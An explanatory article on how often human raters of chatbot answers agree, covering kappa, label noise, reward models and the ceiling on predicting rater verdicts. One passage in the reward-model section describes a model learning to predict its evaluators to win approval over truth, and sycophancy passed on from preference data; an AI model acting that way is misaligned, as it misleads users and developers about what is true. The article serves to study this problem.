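# Disagreement among human raters and how far it limits predicting their verdicts

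## What does it mean to predict a human rater, and what counts as noise?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters (many papers write "annotators" or "labelers"), to judge their models' answers. They use these judgements to train the models and to compare them. In the most common task, the rater sees a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt, and says which is better. Raters often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, which limits how well any person or program can predict what a rater will say. Part of this limit comes from what the predictor does not know about the rater, and part may come from raters who would not give the same verdict twice.

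### One pair and its verdicts

MultiPref, a public dataset of some 10,000 preference pairs, includes the prompt "Would embodiment of an LLM be a prerequisite for sentience?" The user is asking whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, would need a body before it could feel anything. Answer A is a plain no, while answer B leaves the question open. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) shows that one rater preferred B and another preferred A. The paper's other example is a request for five blue cocktails, where one answer goes straight to the first recipe and the other begins with friendly remarks about blue drinks. The two raters disagreed there too, and it is hard to say that either made a mistake.

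Each of these choices is a verdict, the answer one rater gives on one occasion. MultiPref holds four verdicts per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward-modelling paper that used the data. Suppose the other two raters chose A on the sentience question. A developer who keeps only the majority label, the answer most raters gave, would record "A" and lose the one vote for B. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reducing verdicts to the majority label as standard practice.

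The four verdicts are also a small sample from the approval distribution, which gives the probability of each possible verdict on an item over a stated pool of raters and occasions. Four verdicts estimate this distribution poorly. If a pool is divided exactly in half, a sample of four splits two against two only 6 times in 16. Larger samples exist for natural language inference, an older task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues reproduce an item on which 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence about technological advances in general. Of these, 82 chose "entailment" (it follows), 17 chose "neutral" and one chose "contradiction".

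When 82 of 100 raters choose "entailment" and the rest split 17 to 1 between two other labels, a program that answers "entailment" predicts the majority label but gets 18 of the 100 verdicts wrong. A program that outputs 82, 17 and 1 per cent predicts the distribution correctly but still cannot identify the 18 people who will dissent. A claim that a model "predicts human judgement" can refer to predicting the majority label, the distribution or each person's verdict, and these differ a good deal in difficulty.

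### From verdicts to a reward model

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn raters' verdicts into a training signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, which stands in for the raters on answers that no person has read.

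Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparison. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives it from the assumption that each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score of any size, gives

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

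The standard formula uses only the gap between the scores to calculate the probability of approval. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The formula therefore already allows for a model that can predict only the odds of approval, not the verdict itself.

The probability the formula predicts after training depends on whether the developer includes every verdict or only the majority label. Training lowers −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the recorded choices. For the pair with three verdicts for A and one for B, let g be the gap r_A − r_B. If the data contain all four verdicts, their total loss is −3 log sigmoid(g) − log sigmoid(−g), which is lowest where sigmoid(g) equals 3/4, the observed share. If the data contain only the majority label, the loss is −log sigmoid(g), which keeps falling as g grows, so training pushes the predicted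 probability towards 1. A real network fits thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so it will not land exactly on either value, but training still pushes it in these directions.

Accuracy figures can also leave out ties. Some rating interfaces offer "about equal" as an option or ask how much better one answer is, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these scales to a binary signal. *ResponseRank* excluded ties from both training and testing, although they made up 26 per cent of the annotations in the version of MultiPref it used. Xu and colleagues distinguish ties from disagreement, since four raters who all answer "tie" agree that neither answer is better. An accuracy figure computed without ties therefore covers only the cases in which the rater reported a preference.

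The subject matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, because of the final stage of the pipeline. Developers may intend a model to be truthful, but RLHF rewards it for approval. The truthful answer is usually also the one evaluators approve of. When it isn't, a model that has learned to predict its evaluators can collect more reward than one that does what the developers intended, so the two behaviors compete during training. Something similar already happens on a modest scale. Lambert lists sycophancy, flattery or agreement with the user at the expense of truth, among the biases that preference data can easily pass on to the finished model. How much a model could gain by predicting its evaluators depends partly on how predictable they are.

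### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters drawn from the same pool give the same verdict. For a single item, it is the probability that two different raters picked at random agree. Among the hundred people who rated the sentence about electronics, that probability is about 70 per cent: (82 × 81 + 17 × 16) / (100 × 99).

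Some agreement comes from luck. Two people who toss coins over a pair of answers will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater kept their usual mix of verdicts but ignored the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If each rater picks each of two options half the time, p_e is 0.5, so an agreement rate of 73 per cent gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

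The conversion depends on the balance of the labels. If both raters pick the first option 80 per cent of the time, chance alone produces 68 per cent agreement, and the same 73 per cent yields a kappa of only 0.16. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use what they remember about a user's preferences, contains an extreme case. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations; one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 per cent, but kappa was exactly zero, because two people accepting pairs at those rates would agree on 99.5 per cent by chance. A single rejected pair gives almost no information about whether the annotators would agree on bad ones, so the zero does not mean that they did poor work.

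Preference data also include graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better", and researchers often measure agreement on these with a weighted kappa. Zhang and colleagues use the quadratic version, which penalizes a mismatch by the square of its distance on the scale. The penalty is small when both raters prefer A, one slightly and one strongly, and largest when they strongly prefer opposite answers. Weighted and unweighted values are not interchangeable, and neither contains information about why people disagreed.

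### Four things that go by the name of label noise

Machine-learning practitioners have long treated a vote against the majority as noise, an error to outvote or filter out. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made the best-known case against this. Plank argues that a single correct label makes sense for questions on which people overwhelmingly agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but often not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Labels for such questions may differ because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people hold different views or several answers are acceptable. Plank calls all this "human label variation", since "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. When labels vary in this way, keeping only one harms the data, the model trained on them and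 the evaluation that scores the model against them.

The argument is persuasive as a case against discarding votes. For prediction, however, Plank's category is too broad, because an unsure annotator may answer differently tomorrow while a person with a settled view will not. A little notation helps to separate the cases. Suppose that a rater chooses A whenever A's advantage over B, as the rater feels it, is above zero, and that

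felt advantage = q + b + d + e.

The term q is A's advantage by the standard the developer had in mind, b is a bias that the raters share, d is this rater's lasting difference from the others, and e is whatever is specific to this occasion. Asking the same rater again changes only e, while asking a different rater changes both d and e. The bias b stays the same no matter which raters are asked or how often.

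Slips belong mostly in e, because a rater who clicks the wrong button or skims the second answer is unlikely to do so again on the same item. But a rater who misreads an instruction will repeat the mistake on every item it affects until somebody corrects them, and in the data this looks just like a settled opinion. Xu and colleagues suggest better training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces as remedies, but concede that telling slips from legitimate variation remains difficult.

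Attentive people also vary from one occasion to the next, and this occasion noise is the rest of e. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one time to another. Later work suggests that a person holds a mixture of considerations and answers from whichever are foremost in their mind at that moment. Working conditions may add to this variation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the influences on human judgements, along with "annotator drift", a change in labels over time. Some of the variation may not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state distort labels systematically, in which case the distortion would recur under the same conditions.

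The term d stands for lasting differences between people, such as taste, which repeat when the same rater sees the question again and change when a different rater sees it. For example, one MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters had disagreed, in MultiPref and a second dataset, and sorted the causes into ten types. Verbosity was the most frequent, at 38 and 44 per cent, and they concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not rater error. The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, with only moderate agreement among themselves (a kappa just under 0.6), and with a single verdict per rater they could not tell whether somebody who liked the short answer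 once would like it again. Their "errors" category covers faults in the AI answers, which some raters missed or took less seriously. It does not count raters' own slips, though Xu and colleagues cite the study as attributing fewer than a quarter of disagreements to annotation error.

Raters may also disagree persistently because they interpret the question differently, rather than because their tastes differ. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question will not expose the misunderstanding, but a better question can resolve it.

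The term b consists of errors that most raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fluent wrong answer that people prefer to a correct one, and Lambert adds prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has too much influence on the choice. These errors recur when the same rater judges again and when another rater does, so they raise the agreement rate and make verdicts easier to predict. "Noise" is therefore a poor word for them. A majority vote averages out much of d and e but does not reduce b.

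In the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap corresponds to q + b, while d and e are merged into one random term with a fixed bell-like shape (the logistic distribution). A predicted probability of 75 per cent therefore fits both a pool in which three raters in four always choose A and a pool in which every rater chooses A three times in four. In either pool, two different raters agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The pools differ only in self-agreement (the share of items on which one rater gives the same verdict on two occasions), which is 100 per cent in the first and 62.5 per cent in the second. Verdicts on a single pair are therefore not enough to distinguish the pools unless the same person judges that pair more than once.

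### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statistics has two terms for this contrast as it applies to the predictor. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the first with a coin toss, where even the best model of a fair coin can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. They also borrow the example of a forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Similarly, a perfect predictor of a wavering rater would know the probability of each verdict but not which one the rater would give.

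What counts as noise depends on the information the predictor has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two groups of data points overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. In preference data, the rater's identity can be such a feature. A predictor that sees only the two answers has to treat lasting differences between raters as chance, and more pairs from anonymous raters won't help. If it also sees each rater's past verdicts, it can learn those differences. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proposes a separate category for uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source can remove but data from a different source can.

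Researchers disagree about how to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other even on a simple case. Suppose a learner knows that the outcome is either always 0 or always 1. One school considers epistemic uncertainty maximal because the two hypotheses disagree completely, while another considers it close to minimal because only two hypotheses are left. The same problem arises with a new rater who is known to be consistent but whose taste is unknown, and one verdict would show which hypothesis is correct.

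"Systematic" and "epistemic" are not synonyms either, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman use them as such. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating them, because one word describes where an uncertainty comes from and the other describes its nature. A rater's consistent preference for short answers is systematic even if nobody has the data to detect it. It is aleatoric for a predictor that never learns who is rating, and epistemic for one that could look up the rater's history but hasn't yet seen enough of it. The effect of a rater being tired one afternoon is aleatoric for both predictors, unless someone records the time of the rating.

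## How often do people who rate AI answers agree with each other?

Two raters from the same pool who judge the same pair of AI answers agree more often than they would by chance, but not by much. The studies from 2025 and 2026 that give a percentage report agreement rates of 56 to 71 per cent.

The top of that range comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. The first figure is higher because two experts still agree when the three split two against one. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.428. An agreement rate of 71.4 per cent gives exactly this value if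 raters choose each of two options equally often, so the experts apparently had no tie option. Agreement varied somewhat by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, or about 75 and 67 per cent agreement by the same conversion.

People agree much less on which of two arguments is more persuasive. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0 per cent agreement, even among participants who had passed two attention checks. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure interpreted much like kappa, was only 0.118. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), by contrast, three annotators compared 400 pairs of replies by AI caregivers in dementia-care dialogues and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The paper attributes this moderate value to the subjectivity of the task, but this value is higher than the experts' value for law. Each pair contained one reply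 from the researchers' trained system and one from a baseline, so many pairs may have had a clear winner.

Two other studies collected new verdicts on pairs of answers that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, published in 2022 with one verdict each. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 of these pairs, with two students per pair. The two students agreed on 59 per cent of the pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three crowdworkers judge each of 1,000 pairs and found an alpha of 0.25, which corresponds to about 62 per cent agreement when raters choose between two answers and pick each equally often. They also report a rate of 59 per cent, which appears to be how often their raters matched Anthropic's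 original verdict.

### Diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual verdicts behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four verdicts each. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters, all from the recruitment site Prolific, while *ResponseRank* gives 227. For HelpSteer2, the chip maker Nvidia hired about 1,000 people in the United States through the data-labelling company Scale AI. In the data Zhang and colleagues used, these raters scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale rather than comparing answers, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference. Their analysis covers about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs with three to five raters each, including pairs that Nvidia had left out of its release because the raters disagreed too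 much.

Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Written as a formula, the measure is

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared distance between two verdicts on the same pair) / (mean squared distance expected by chance).

In MultiPref, the average squared distance between two verdicts on the same pair is 73 per cent of the average for verdicts matched at random. In HelpSteer2, it is 61 per cent.

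Zhang and colleagues also counted "diverging" pairs, which made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. A pair counts as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between the two scores is a slight preference, and a larger difference is a significant one. A pair does not count if two raters find A slightly better and two find B slightly better, but it does if three find A much better and the fourth finds B slightly better. A pair with three votes for A and one tie probably does not count, since the paper describes pairs as high-agreement when nobody rejected the majority's choice.

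Which dataset shows more disagreement depends on this rule. When Zhang and colleagues counted only pairs where one rater significantly preferred A and another significantly preferred B, HelpSteer2 had the larger share, at 15 per cent compared with 11 per cent for MultiPref. The number of raters also matters. If nine people in ten would choose A, two raters disagree 18 per cent of the time, but at least one rater dissents in 27 per cent of groups of three, 34 per cent of groups of four and 41 per cent of groups of five. MultiPref's larger share of diverging pairs may partly reflect its fourth rater.

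### Agreement before and after filtering

Some published values are far higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs of answers, judged by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. But before calculating kappa, the team kept only the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still more than two points apart. They attribute the high value partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

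*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Nvidia paper that used the same method, shows how much the filtering contributes. HelpSteer2's raters compared the two answers directly as well as scoring them, and their raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest verdicts and removing the 10 per cent of pairs with too wide a spread raised kappa to 0.843. Removing another 22 per cent of pairs because their average verdict rounded to zero, as happens when two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, raised it to 0.878. The HelpSteer3 paper compares its 0.890 with 0.878, but its own calculation includes pairs that average zero, so 0.843 is the closer comparison.

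Selecting the closest verdicts can make raters appear to agree when they don't. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one, so the three closest verdicts would agree on every pair of answers. The six-point scale and the smaller groups weaken this effect but do not remove it.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, reviewed the work, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest scores. A final filter on disagreement raised it to 0.791, by which point about half of all the annotations had been removed. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better rating and how much from heavier filtering. The team acknowledged that people can disagree because a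 question is subjective, rather than because they misunderstood the task, and chose a cutoff meant to balance the amount of data against the noise. Filtering may well make sense for training a reward model, but only the raw values estimate how often people agree.

### Earlier figures

The best-known older figures come from a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators in that project agreed 72 per cent of the time overall, and that taking the most common verdict of three people raised the rate to 77 per cent. When the project's researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. Some of their original disagreement may therefore have come from one of them overlooking something,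 though people may also give way to each other in discussion.

Another common figure is the 63 per cent from Anthropic's 2022 assistant data, which de Langis and colleagues cite. Gooding and Mansoor describe it as the rate of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Such a rate reflects both disagreement within each group and differences between the groups, so we can't infer from it how often two researchers, or two crowdworkers, agreed. For example, if 90 per cent of researchers and 60 per cent of crowdworkers prefer answer A in some pair, a researcher and a crowdworker will agree 58 per cent of the time, two researchers 82 per cent, and two crowdworkers 52 per cent.

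| Dataset | Year | Who rated | Raters per pair | Tie option | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caregivers' replies | 2026 | Annotators | 3 | Apparently yes (three labels) | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
| Research reports | 2026 | 16 experts | 3 | Apparently no | 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
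| Persuasive arguments | 2026 | Participants who passed attention checks | Several | Apparently no | 56.0%; alpha 0.118 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Anthropic pairs, new verdicts | 2025 | 300 crowdworkers | 3 | No | Alpha 0.25, or about 62% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Anthropic pairs, new verdicts | 2025 | 33 students | 2 | Yes | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 people, many of them specialists | 3–5 | No | Weighted kappa 0.890, filtered | Wang and colleagues |
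| MultiPref | 2024 | Crowdworkers, half of the verdicts from people with relevant graduate degrees | 4 | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.268; 39% diverging | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, scores | 2024 | About 1,000 crowdworkers | 3–5 | Equal scores possible | Weighted kappa 0.389; 24% diverging | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, comparisons | 2024 | Scale AI's crowdworkers | 3–5 | No | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered | Wang and colleagues |
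| Summaries | 2020 | Researchers and crowdworkers | Varied | No | 72% | Gooding and Mansoor |
| Anthropic assistant data | 2022 | Researchers against crowdworkers | Two pools | Not comparable | 63% between pools | de Langis and colleagues |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Besides filtering, several features of a study can change its agreement figure by ten points or more, so the order of studies in the table is not a reliable ranking of how careful their raters were.

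The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed on 59 per cent of pairs if both had to give the same verdict, including "no preference". If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, the figure rises to 81 per cent. Dropping every pair on which either student had no preference would give about 74 per cent, assuming that the students' "no preference" verdicts coincided only as often as chance predicts. The lenient rule also raises the agreement expected by chance. With the students' mix of verdicts, random ones would match 68 per cent of the time under the lenient rule and 36 per cent under the strict one, so 81 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

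Without a tie option, raters who see no difference between two answers have to guess. Nvidia removed the option for HelpSteer2-Preference because it wanted raters to look harder at small differences, and some probably did. But if raters guess on a fifth of the pairs and agree on 80 per cent of the others, the overall agreement rate falls to 74 per cent. Adding options can also increase agreement. For *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label 160 Anthropic pairs again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the choices. Fleiss' kappa was higher for pairs about harmlessness than for pairs about helpfulness. The researchers suspect that annotators often agreed that both answers to a harmful request were bad, whereas Anthropic's original format would have made them choose one.

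The difference in quality between the two answers affects agreement at least as much. Gooding and Mansoor reproduce two comparisons from the summarization project, each with 22 votes. The vote was 11 to 11 when both summaries sensibly described a question about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip. In the other comparison, all 22 votes went to a summary explaining that the writer is dating a man who is separated from his wife but still lives with her, over one that garbled the situation. The project's researchers agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time when one summary came from a weaker baseline and the other from a person. Both figures come from researchers on the same project doing the same task, so the 15-point difference probably comes mostly from the pairs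 of summaries being compared.

A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but Gooding and Mansoor's experiment suggests that high agreement is a poor goal. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement worked worst, but the best accuracy came from a set with a range of agreement levels, not from the set with the highest agreement. They argue that easy comparisons mostly teach superficial things, such as avoiding bad grammar, and that human judgement is more useful where the difference is harder to see.

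Answers can also differ in matters of taste rather than quality, and larger differences of this kind may lower agreement. *Community Alignment*, a multilingual dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), contains answers generated to differ from each other, because language models otherwise tend to produce similar ones. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Low agreement on these answers would not show that the raters were careless, because the dataset was designed to bring out differences in what people prefer.

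Studies also differ in how they instruct and recruit raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked their students to judge "quality" and deliberately left it undefined to allow personal interpretations. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code, and told raters which faults to penalize. Rules like these should increase agreement, partly by limiting what raters consider. The vendors who hire the raters may matter too. Scale AI's pairs received more strong verdicts, with peaks near 2 points in either direction, while those handled by the translation company Translated clustered around zero. Kappa was also lower for Translated's pairs, at 0.857 against nearly 0.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, but Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, in languages other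 than English.

Like plain kappa, weighted kappa depends on how varied the verdicts are, which makes this comparison even harder. In HelpSteer2, for example, nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4, so raters had little to distinguish. Even after all the filtering, kappa was only 0.428 for coherence, compared with 0.791 for helpfulness.

### Scores or comparisons

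Developers often prefer comparisons to scores because two people can use a five-point scale differently and still agree on which answer is better. In HelpSteer2, direct comparisons had a raw kappa of 0.489, compared with 0.389 for preferences calculated from the scores. The raters came from the same project, but the scales differ, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the assumption more directly by having the same students do both tasks on the same pairs at different times. Strict agreement was 59 per cent for comparisons and 54 per cent for preferences calculated from scores, while lenient agreement was 81 and 86 per cent. The kappas were 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores. They conclude that comparisons are no more reliable than scores, which seems fair for their data. Pairs that divided the students in one format often did not in the other.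 The correlation between the two sets of disagreements was only 0.2, so most of the pairs they call ambiguous were ambiguous in only one format.

Experts on Chinese painting agreed more when they compared works than when they scored them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, do both with the same works. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from scores. Each expert's comparison ranking drew on about 24 judgements per painting, while a score is a single judgement, and averaging alone could make the comparison rankings steadier. Zhao, Lin and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgements. The result may not carry over to single verdicts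 on chatbot answers, because it concerns specialists' whole rankings of paintings.

### How raters read the answers

Agreement rates don't show how people reached their verdicts. De Langis and colleagues recorded part of that process with an interface that blurred the prompt and both answers. Participants moved the mouse over the text to reveal it, which let the program log what they read and in what order.

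Raters reread some of the text in 54 per cent of trials, most often the answer they went on to choose. They skipped more of the answer they rejected, mainly towards the end, so they could easily miss a mistake in the last paragraph. But raters read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58 per cent) or disagreed (57 per cent), so skimming does not explain the disagreement in this study.

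Switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among raters who disagreed. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and moved between sections slightly more often. Re-reading in general was more common among raters who agreed, even though switching involves re-reading. This is probably because many people return once to the answer they favor to check it, while those who keep switching have not made up their minds. De Langis and colleagues interpret the switching as indecision.

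The differences are small, and the tests do not separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the pair of answers. Two evenly matched answers could make people both switch more and disagree more, even if switching has no effect on the verdict. Using the mouse also made reading slower than usual, and the study left out the longest tenth of the texts. But if switching does reflect indecision, some of these raters might have chosen the other answer on another day, and part of the apparent disagreement between raters would come from individual raters being unsure.

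## Does the agreement rate between people cap the accuracy of a model?

A model can match people's verdicts more often than people match each other, although researchers who build language software have often treated the agreement rate between people as the highest accuracy a model could reach. If two people agree on only 63 per cent of preference pairs, a model trained on their verdicts can still match a person on more than 63 per cent. This is possible because a rater sometimes holds a minority view, while a model can predict the more popular answer every time. The agreement rate still limits how far the model's accuracy can exceed it.

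### From an agreement rate to a ceiling

Suppose that a share p of the pool prefers the first answer in some pair. A predictor that sees the prompt and both answers, but knows nothing about the rater, does best by always naming the favourite. It is right with probability

c = max(p, 1 − p).

Two raters agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second, which happens with probability

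a = p² + (1 − p)².

When raters split 75:25 on an item, a model that predicts the majority verdict matches a randomly chosen rater 75 per cent of the time, but two randomly chosen raters agree only 62.5 per cent of the time.

The agreement rate a = c² + (1 − c)² is never higher than c. Since c is at least one half, 1 − c is at most c, so replacing one factor of (1 − c) with c cannot lower the total. The new total is c² + (1 − c)c, which equals c. The rates a and c are equal only if the pool is unanimous or evenly split.

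A dataset mixes pairs with different splits. Let A be the average agreement rate over all the pairs and C the average of c, which is the predictability ceiling for a single verdict. Since a is at most c on every pair, A is at most C. To find an upper limit for C, solve a = 2c² − 2c + 1 for c, which gives c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. This curve rises less and less steeply as a grows. For a curve of that shape, the average height at several points never exceeds the height at the average point (Jensen's inequality). Together, the two limits are

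A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Neri and Levi published this range in 2006 for perception experiments in which one person judges the same stimulus twice. The same algebra applies to two raters drawn at random from one pool.

Where C falls in the range depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If a pool of raters splits 75:25 on every pair, its agreement rate is 62.5 per cent and its ceiling is 75 per cent, the top of the range. A pool that is unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest has the same agreement rate (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625), but its ceiling is also 62.5 per cent, because no predictor can do better than chance on the divided pairs.

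If two people agree 72.6 per cent of the time, slightly above the 72 per cent from the 2020 summarization project, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 72.6 and 83.6 per cent. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, so the ceiling is at most 82.7 per cent. For the persuasive arguments, agreement was 56.0 per cent, so the ceiling is at most 67.3 per cent. If raters choose each answer equally often, 2A − 1 equals kappa, where A is the agreement rate, and the upper limit becomes (1 + √kappa) / 2.

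To narrow the range, researchers need at least four verdicts on each pair. Three aren't enough because, with two options, the agreement rate A fixes the share of unanimous pairs at (3A − 1) / 2, however the disagreement is spread. A fourth verdict helps distinguish the two pools, since four raters would split two against two on 21 per cent of pairs in the 75:25 pool and on 28 per cent in the pool that mixes unanimity with coin flips.

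### When the range applies

The formula applies only if both raters come from the same pool. In the earlier example, a researcher and a crowdworker agree 58 per cent of the time, so the formula would give an upper limit of 70 per cent. Yet a predictor of researchers' verdicts could be right 90 per cent of the time, because 90 per cent of researchers prefer the same answer. The 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers therefore can't be used to calculate an upper limit for either group.

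The raters must also judge independently. The summarization researchers raised their agreement to about 95 per cent by talking to each other. A rate measured after discussion does not limit how well a model can predict what people choose on their own. The formula also changes if raters can choose a tie, because there are then three possible verdicts instead of two.

C is also a ceiling only if the predictor isn't given the rater's identity. If three-quarters of the raters always choose the first answer and the rest always choose the second, a predictor given the rater's identity could get every verdict right.

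The range also doesn't guarantee that a given model will do better than A. The lower limit applies to the best possible predictor, and a real model may fail to identify the answer most raters prefer. A model can also estimate the approval distribution perfectly and still do no better than A. If it answers at random in proportion to the raters' votes, naming the first answer 75 per cent of the time when 75 per cent of raters prefer it, it matches people only 62.5 per cent of the time, just as another rater would.

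### Predicting one verdict or the majority

Many studies score models against the majority label, which is often easier to predict than a single verdict. If raters split 75:25, the more popular answer wins a vote among three raters 84 per cent of the time, a vote among five 90 per cent of the time, and a vote among a very large panel almost always. If raters are evenly divided on a pair, a larger panel makes no difference because the winner is still a matter of chance. An agreement rate of 62.5 per cent is therefore compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 62.5 to 90 per cent when the target is the majority label from five raters.

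In one example, from *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 speaking-test performances. The scores of two raters had an average correlation of only 0.39. A single rater's scores had a higher average correlation, about 0.6, with the mean of all 80, because averaging cancels most of the individual variation. Raters differed widely, and the median rater reached 0.73. The theoretical maximum for a program that predicts this mean is 0.99, so a program at 0.8 would beat the median rater and still have room to improve.

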